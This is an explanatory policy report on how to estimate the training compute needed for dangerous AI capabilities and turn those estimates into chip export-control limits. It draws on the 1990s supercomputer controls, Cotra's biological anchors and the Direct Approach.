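# Projecting the compute needed for critical AI capabilities, and using the projections to set export-control limits

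## Training compute, dangerous capabilities and export limits: the background

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. It matters to governments because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and because the chips that do the arithmetic are physical goods whose export a state can block. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the restrictions, though unevenly, since then. The aim is to limit Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute they need to develop and run frontier models (the most capable at a given date), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also mentions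 Chinese policies for putting commercial advances in chips and AI to military use.

Any such restriction rests on a judgment, stated or not, about how much computation a dangerous ability requires.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals.

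FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. People often confuse the two. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has covered and the rate to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. Two A100s would perform the same total in half a week. In practice chips do less, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or for other chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent of top speed on its methods page, *Estimation*.

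For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. For these models, N should include only the active parameters.

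DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much that last point matters. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report. So:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give an answer 33 times too high. At 40 percent utilization, about 2,500 A100s would need a year to do the training, though DeepSeek may have used other chips.

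Many developers publish neither N nor D. Analysts then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and running time. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI had little more than a statement that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. It assumed a number format and 30 percent utilization, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The error depends on how much the analyst has to assume. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way where a developer reports the details, 10 where some are ambiguous, and 31 where the estimate is mostly informed guesswork, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-4. Analysts can also estimate compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test performance, because they are already based on test performance.

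The figure of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training, the main training run. It excludes the considerable post-training that DeepSeek did next. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding and other fields, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It then merged them by training a single model to imitate the specialists. The figure also excludes inference, the running of the finished model. A single run takes little compute. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP to run once, so a trillion runs use as much compute as the training did. With hundreds of millions of users, inference can use more compute over a model's life than training did.

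In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because further training then usually added only about 1 percent more. That advice is now dated, and a training total describes a model less completely than it did then. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the same formula, a quarter of the larger model's total, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports comparable results on reasoning tasks when the smaller model is allowed to reason at greater length before it answers.

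### Why regulators look at compute

Even so, compute has advantages over other measures. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can calculate C in advance, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires an existing model. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, even without seeing the model.

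Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold applies to rich companies but not to universities and small firms, at least for a while. The compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Several legislators have written a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into rules. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

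Compute suits export control mainly because it needs specialized chips that few firms make. Nvidia's H100 alone accounts for most of the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. A government can police the sales of a few companies much more easily than it can control research ideas, which spread through papers and the people who know them.

Compute thresholds are limited because they measure an input to training. Heim and Koessler, who favour such thresholds, call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. Domestic regulation can work this way, but export control mostly cannot, because a government can't recall exported chips if a later test shows that a model is dangerous.

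### Capability milestones

Governments that set export limits want to delay particular AI abilities. A capability milestone is a defined ability whose arrival would change the risk. Its compute requirement is the least training compute a developer needs to reach it at a given date. The definition includes a date because the requirement falls as methods improve.

AI companies have written milestones of this kind into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

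The first capability is helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training real help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create a known threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the wording does not specify whether one novice in ten thousand must succeed or all of them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* points out that, besides a model's help, would-be attackers still need laboratories and materials, though it does not treat that barrier as absolute.

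Another such capability is attacking a company network without human direction, from breaking in to completing the operation. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber capability includes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", so the threshold depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably" hardened. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model High. Later in 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above.

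The last example is the automation of AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, split this milestone into a model that can fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher and a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The second is much more serious. It would also make the other compute estimates too high, because a model that finds better training methods lowers the compute needed for every other capability, including helping novices with bioweapons.

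An estimate of the compute needed for a capability applies only to one exact wording of that capability. An estimate for the entry-level researcher is of little use for predicting the dramatic speed-up. Companies also revise their wordings often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. The examples also differ in how much compute they need after training. Advising a novice may take a few conversations, while attacking a network takes a long sequence of steps. Automated research changes little unless many copies of the model run at once, which requires many chips.

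### What an export control can limit

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the combined answers to four questions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019): what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. Even a low-technology consumer product can need a licence if the destination is under embargo or the end use is prohibited (BIS, 2020).

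Officials can approve exports that require a licence, and they review applications either with a presumption of denial or case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved direct US exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chips rated at or above 21,000 in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed, remain under the presumption of denial. The policy also limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. This ceiling depends on American demand, not on any estimate of what a Chinese developer could do with the chips.

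A company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a data center abroad. In November 2026, BIS began to limit this rented capacity. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

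Export controls can also target model weights, the trained parameters stored as a file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. The control could not have covered a model like DeepSeek-V4, whose weights anyone can download.

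In 2026 the US government briefly tried a more direct control. On June 12 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, traces the letter to reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

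The letter named two models and no quantity of compute. Officials could target the dangerous ability directly because the models already existed and belonged to an American company that would obey. A government that wants to delay the same ability in another country has neither advantage. It has to act before the model exists, and no exporter can check whether a shipment will one day train a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. The government therefore has to write its rule in terms of hardware or operations, using a measure that an exporter can check on the day of sale, such as a speed, a number of chips or a total capacity.

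### From a milestone to a cutoff

Getting from one to the other takes six steps:

1. Define the milestone.
2. Estimate its compute requirement today.
3. Estimate how fast that requirement falls.
4. Convert the operations into a number of chips running for a period of time.
5. Estimate how many chips the restricted country can get whatever the exporting government does.
6. Choose the cutoff, the number in the rule above which an exporter needs a licence or the government refuses the export.

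Suppose, hypothetically, that a milestone requires 10^26 FLOP today and that the requirement falls to a third each year. An A100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a 100-day training run would take about 93,000 chips now and 31,000 a year from now. If the restricted country can get 50,000 chips despite export controls, refusing to sell it more would delay the start of a 100-day run by about seven months. A developer there could cut the delay to less than three months by starting at once and training for 186 days, the time 50,000 chips need to perform 10^26 FLOP.

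Suppose the estimate in the second step is wrong by a factor of ten, the middle of Epoch AI's three error bands for existing models. If the milestone requires 10^25 FLOP, the country already has more than enough chips and the control causes no delay. If it requires 10^27 FLOP, the country has to wait more than two and a half years before it can complete the training in 100 days.

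## How supercomputer export limits were derived from what weapons work required

In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of supercomputers to countries such as China and Russia, where weapons designers and armed forces could have used them. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford University study to help decide which computers should need a licence. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), proposed setting the limit between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the best computers that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. The ceiling is the performance needed by the least demanding important military application above that floor.

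The rules of the time measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Officials calculated this figure from the hardware alone, mainly using each processor's instruction speed and the length of the numbers it handles. One MTOPS is roughly a million FLOP/s. The Nvidia A100 chip is more than a thousand times faster than the 7,000 MTOPS threshold the US set for civilian buyers in China in 1996.

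Goodman and colleagues argued that an export limit makes sense only if three premises hold. First, some problems of great military importance require powerful computers. Second, hostile countries have the skills and industry to use the results, since a fighter design is of little use to a country that cannot build the aircraft. Third, governments can control the machines.

### Finding the ceiling

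The study began with about 700 computing projects at the Defense Department. A department database recorded which computers the projects used and hoped to buy, but not the minimum computing power they needed. Goodman and colleagues therefore interviewed engineers from a small fraction of the projects. They asked which computer was the least powerful that could still do the work, then looked up its MTOPS rating. The engineers found the question odd because they were used to asking for more computing power. The study took about three months.

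Some of the answers, in MTOPS:

| Application | Machine in use | Least that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing a candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Tracking cruise missiles by infrared from a ship | 8,980 (for development) | about 7,400 |
| Modelling sound in shallow water, to detect submarines | up to 21,125 | 8,000–9,600 |
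| Forecasting weather for military operations at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | more than 10,000 |

Nuclear weapons and codebreaking were the traditional reasons for controlling supercomputer exports, but neither provided a usable performance limit. The designers of the first atomic bombs used mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was more than enough to design a basic weapon. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, a level already too low to control. They also needed data from test explosions, and without those data probably no computer at the time would have been enough. Codebreakers who try every possible key can split the work among any number of cheap machines, so limiting each machine's speed hardly hinders them.

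The minimum performance needed to design conventional weapons depended on how long the designers were willing to wait. Goodman and colleagues found that most such programs could run on weaker equipment given more time, and that more than two-thirds of the research and development work they had data on could run on machines below the floor. Real-time military tasks had much firmer requirements. A ship's computer, for example, has to detect a cruise missile before it arrives, and it has to fit on the ship. Virtually all the operational tasks in the study needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000.

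### Finding the floor

The study set the floor at the speed of the fastest computer that hostile countries could build themselves or the fastest Western computer that exporters could not keep track of, whichever was faster. By 1995 the Western computer was faster, because makers of office workstations had begun to put many processors in one machine.

Whether a machine could be controlled depended on several things, including its size, its price, the number sold, whether dealers sold it and whether it could be upgraded. Upgrades caused the most difficulty. In 1994 Silicon Graphics priced a two-processor version of its PowerChallenge at $128,000 and an 18-processor version at $1.2 million. Customers could add processor boards to such machines without the maker's help, so a small computer sold legally could be expanded past the limit without anyone outside the building knowing. Goodman and colleagues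 assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch, when second-hand machines came on the market, though they conceded that one year might be more accurate for some models.

On the two-year assumption, the floor was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995. The projected floor was 4,800 MTOPS for 1996, 7,600 for 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

### Placing the limit, and what happens when the floor rises

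The floor was 4,200 and a cluster of military applications started at about 7,000, so Goodman and colleagues saw two sensible places for the limit. A government could set it just above the floor and control everything it could, or set it just under 7,000, which would release computers for very few additional applications and stay enforceable for longer. They saw little reason to go higher, since a limit between 7,000 and 10,000 would release the computers needed for missile tracking and submarine detection. They also suggested weighing lost sales, and would have accepted losing control over a few military applications if a large civilian market lay at the same level.

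The gap narrows as ordinary computers improve and raise the floor, while the requirement of a fixed problem stays the same or gradually falls as programmers find better methods. Once the floor passes a requirement, hardware controls can no longer keep anyone from running that application, and the ceiling moves up to the next higher requirement. By the study's projections, the floor would pass the missile tracker's 7,400 MTOPS during 1997 and every requirement in the table above by 2000.

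New applications that need more computing power can reopen the gap. If none appear, no valid limit remains and the policy loses its purpose. The method also fails if the world's fastest computers are just many ordinary ones joined together, because then a government can't control anything above the floor.

### The limits the government adopted

Earlier limits had followed the machines on sale. The supercomputer definition that the Commerce Department proposed in 1988, 160 million FLOP/s, was simply the peak speed of the Cray-1, a well-known supercomputer of the 1970s. From 1991 the limits for countries such as China and Russia ran as follows:

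| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| Up to January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS, after several increases |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The MTOPS limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eleven years. Only the 1996 change followed the study at all closely, and only in part. Its limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers matches the low end of the cluster of applications. Its limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers is less than half the study's lower bound, and the officials responsible could not explain it to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

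GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticized the study itself. GAO found no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study had not calculated what tracking them would cost, and its estimates of how many units would make a model untrackable ranged from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues had examined only American uses, although they had been told to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

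The second criticism is hard to answer, because one of the three premises went untested. The first is partly a disagreement about what "available" means. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found none from which China and Russia could readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS without restrictions, whereas the study focused mostly on American machines leaking through dealers and the second-hand market. At the hearing printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), GAO's witness reported that the Commerce Department had dismissed foreign availability as "an outdated Cold War concept". Neither side had good data on leakage. When GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine past the limit, they offered none.

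A Commerce Department press release, which Young (1998) reproduced in *HPC Report*, later credited the study with correctly predicting that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This is weaker support for the study than it sounds, because 2,000 MTOPS is well below the disputed floor and a computer can be widely available in shops and still be possible to track.

The 1996 change quickly reduced the number of export licences American officials approved for such computers, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. By September 1997 China had bought 77 machines above 2,000 MTOPS with no individual licence. Sellers now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was military, which GAO thought they often could not do. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.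 Congress responded by requiring sellers to give the government ten days' notice before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries.

The Energy Department finished a study of foreign nuclear programs in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed. The department concluded that India and Pakistan might now benefit more from computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had just gathered data from underground nuclear tests. A requirement in MTOPS therefore could not by itself show how much a computer would help, since that also depended on the test data a country had.

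Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Military uses of supercomputers were plentiful, but it was increasingly difficult to find one that strongly met all three premises. To address the upgrade problem, they also considered licensing each computer at the highest performance it could reach rather than its performance on the day of export.

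After that, the government relied mostly on the floor. In effect, it kept raising the limit to follow the market and stopped estimating the ceiling. Its case for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 concentrated on how widely available such computers were. GAO found that this case did not fully meet the requirements of a 1998 law, which called for, among other things, an assessment of what the newly released computers could do for foreign militaries.

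### Networked machines and the change of measure

Clusters of cheap networked workstations were the hardest problem for the method, because no part of them was easy to control. By 1995 anyone could connect the machines with standard cables and coordinate them with free software from the internet.

Goodman and colleagues nevertheless left clusters out of the floor, because clusters were poor at many of the tasks that mattered. A slow network delays processors that have to exchange results constantly. In one test of a weather model, 16 workstations with a combined rating of about 640 MTOPS took four times as long as a single Cray processor rated at 500. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as codebreaking and some image analysis. The MTOPS rating did not reflect how a machine's usefulness varied with the task.

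Leaving clusters out was reasonable in 1995, but networks soon improved. One of the 1998 study's main findings was that smaller systems could be combined to work on large problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective. It cited experts who said that MTOPS was outdated and no longer valid, and that no other measure would solve the problem of clusters made from uncontrolled parts.

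In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is the peak speed of each processor in trillions of FLOP/s, counting only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. W is a weight, 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new limit for countries such as China was 0.75. A computer with non-vector processors reached that limit at a peak of 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, and one with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion.

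The weights partly answered the complaint that MTOPS ignored a computer's design, but APP still left out memory and the speed of the links between processors, both of which Goodman and colleagues had wanted a new measure to include. APP also suits AI poorly, because AI training mostly uses shorter numbers than the 64-bit ones that physical simulations often need. An A100 is less than a tenth as fast on 64-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so APP misses most of the chip's speed. Current rules for AI chips use total processing performance instead.

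### How far the precedent applies to AI

Networks are an even bigger problem for limits on AI computing. Developers routinely train large models on thousands of connected chips, using software that splits the work among them. A limit on the speed of one machine would therefore hinder an AI developer much less than it hindered a military weather forecaster in 1995. The 12-million-TPP rule of November 2026 partly addresses this by counting the total capacity that a data center provides to Chinese companies.

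The firmest requirements in the 1995 study were for computing speed, because calculations for tracking a missile or forecasting a storm had to finish in time to be useful. An AI training run instead requires a total amount of computation, so a developer with slower or fewer chips can train for longer. In that respect, AI training is more like aircraft design, for which the study found no clear minimum, than missile tracking.

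The largest difference from AI is that weapons engineers could judge how much compute they needed from programs that already existed. A team that had run a missile tracker on an 8,980 MTOPS computer could judge whether 7,400 MTOPS would be enough, and could test it. Even so, the computer a program used was a poor guide to what it required. The F-117A's designers used a computer more than 200 times as powerful as the minimum that senior scientists at Lockheed, the aircraft's maker, later thought would have been enough. Similarly, the compute used for the first AI model to reach a milestone is enough to reach it, but the true requirement may be far lower.

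Even that figure is unavailable until a model has reached the milestone. If no model can yet attack company networks unaided, nobody can test how small a training run would have produced one. A government that wants to set its limit in advance has to infer the requirement from theory or from the performance of weaker models.

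## Estimating the requirement from theory: brain comparisons and text indistinguishable from a human's

There are two methods for estimating the compute needed for an ability that no model has yet shown. One compares AI training with the computation done by human brains or by evolution. The other uses a formula for how a model's prediction errors shrink as compute grows to calculate how much compute it would need for its writing to pass for a person's. Both methods were developed to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Their estimates have errors far larger than a factor of ten, and even a tenfold error can make an export control useless.

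### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative AI", a model that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her figures assume the training methods of 2020.

Cotra put the human brain's computation at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much to run at human speed, because engineers' designs were probably less efficient than the brain's. To get from running the model to training it, she used this formula:

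training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well. A guess at the next word can be checked in about a second, while a business decision may take months to judge. Training needs K × P^0.8 trials of H seconds each, with K at about 1,700. Cotra based this term on how existing models' need for data grew with their size.

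She worked one small example, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP for each second, and a horizon of one hour:

10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

For transformative AI, she used about 10^16 FLOP per second and 3 × 10^14 parameters. She did not know the horizon, so she split it into three ranges, and added three anchors that replace parts of the formula with a quantity from biology. She gave each of the six a probability of being the right guide:

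| Anchor | Basis | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
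| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons appeared | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent went to the possibility that even the evolution figure was too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because models need far more examples than people do. She estimated that GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. For the evolution anchor, she assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's performing 10^4 FLOP/s. She said she had not investigated those inputs thoroughly.

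Cotra then ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, roughly the largest training run of 2019. She reasoned that if 10^23 had been enough, some company would already have trained such a model and made a fortune from it. She also reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27. These changes removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28.

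The medians in the table span fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Half of that span lies between the short and long horizons, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued that a long horizon might be needed because a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected brains for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback on a similar timescale. A shorter horizon might be enough because human graders can reward a good step at once if they understand where it leads, and engineers may be able to build long reasoning out of short pieces that are easier to train.

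Cotra also tried a rule for mixing timescales, in which a fixed share of the training examples teaches the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder teaches skills ten times longer, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent. That choice changes the compute requirement about 150,000-fold, and Cotra had no data to guide it.

### What the later models kept and changed

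Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept Cotra's range of requirements and added the effect of AI on its own development. It measured the requirements in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10^36 FLOP, and AI able to do a fifth of it, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32. He thought the gap could be from one to eight orders of magnitude, based on indirect evidence such as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and the relation between brain size and intelligence. In the model, algorithms and chips improve faster as AI takes over research tasks, which brings the next level of automation sooner. This feedback, along with higher assumed spending, moved the median date for full automation from Cotra's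 2053 to 2043.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds a similar link between compute and automation into a model of the whole economy. Users can enter their own figure for the compute that full automation requires and see the projected effects on investment and growth. Because the requirement is an input, GATE's results aren't independent evidence for it. Epoch AI notes that the model also simplifies by leaving out the supply and quality of data and treating better algorithms as a single multiplier on compute.

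Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from the rate of algorithmic progress, the input Cotra said she had spent the least time on. With the rates corrected, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

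A forecast's date is a weak test of the compute requirement behind it. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. Astral Codex Ten comes close to concluding that the anchors were sound and only the growth rate was wrong. It points out that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, sits near the middle of the range, and that dropping all the others barely changes the forecast. But a forecaster can tolerate a tenfold error in the requirement, while an official deciding how many chips to withhold can't, because the number of chips would be wrong by the same factor.

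Some defenders of the method claim only that it sets bounds on AI timelines. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on Cold Takes, a blog that explained Cotra's work to general readers, takes this position and agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the method. The AI Futures Project replaced the anchors because it judged that, by 2025, trends in models' scores on coding tasks were better evidence of the requirement than comparisons with the brain. Its forecasts are still sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether progress on longer tasks speeds up, could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

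### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, looked for a method that experiments could check. They started from the idea behind Alan Turing's imitation game, that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model must be at least about as competent. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end before that, so the program must play at roughly grandmaster level. Similarly, if a judge needs 10,000 tokens of text to spot a model, the model can write something as long as a scientific paper that passes for human work.

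The method, which became known as the Direct Approach, therefore has to relate training compute to the number of tokens a judge must read. It does this through the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats.

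In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their average loss. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for training compute. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove because even a perfect reader can't always guess an author's next word. The other two terms are the reducible loss, and they shrink as N and D increase, respectively.

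For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the formula favours about 3.3 × 10^11 parameters and 5.0 × 10^13 tokens. The reducible loss is then:

406.4/(3.3 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(5.0 × 10^13)^0.28 ≈ 0.049 + 0.060 ≈ 0.109 nats per token

Reducible loss also measures evidence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each token is to come from a person and how likely it is to come from the model. As this judge reads human text, each token multiplies the odds that a person wrote it by e^0.109, or about 1.12, on average. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches 100 to 1 after:

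ln(100)/0.109 ≈ 42 tokens

That is only about 30 words. For its text to stay indistinguishable from a human's for 10,000 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of 4.6/10,000, or 0.00046 nats, which is 237 times smaller. In the Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.154 when developers choose the best model size and amount of data for each compute budget C. Reducing it 237-fold therefore takes 237^6.5 times as much compute, which brings the total to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. By coincidence, that is close to Cotra's estimate for the whole of animal evolution.

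No human judge is ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence a person gets from each token by a "slowdown" factor. A slowdown of 50 means that the person needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would then pass as human for about 2,100 tokens, and the compute needed to pass for 10,000 tokens falls to about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

The table gives the compute requirement in FLOP for several combinations, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

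| Tokens before the judge reaches 100 to 1 | Ideal judge | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 50 | Slowdown 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^35 | 10^28 | 10^24 | 10^19 |
| 10,000 | 10^41 | 10^35 | 10^30 | 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 10^48 | 10^41 | 10^37 | 10^32 |

The published chart uses a lower standard of proof, 90 percent confidence instead of odds of 100 to 1. A judge who needs less certainty decides sooner, so a model has to be better to go undetected for the same number of tokens. By the paper's formula, the lower standard raises every figure in the table by nearly three orders of magnitude, to about 10^44 FLOP for the ideal judge at 10,000 tokens and 10^33 with a slowdown of 50.

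### Which assumption matters most

Because loss falls so slowly as compute increases, errors in the formula's other inputs produce much larger errors in the compute requirement. Doubling the task length or halving the slowdown multiplies the requirement by about 90. A tenfold change in either multiplies or divides it by more than three million.

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown or the task length, so they averaged the guesses of Epoch AI's staff. They put the slowdown between about 10 and 289, and the task length needed for transformative AI between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, with a 15 percent chance that each value is below its range and a 15 percent chance that it is above. The compute requirement changes by between nine and ten orders of magnitude across the slowdown range, and by almost eleven across the task-length range. Barnett and Besiroglu thought task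 length was probably the larger uncertainty, since for many tasks there is only intuition to go on.

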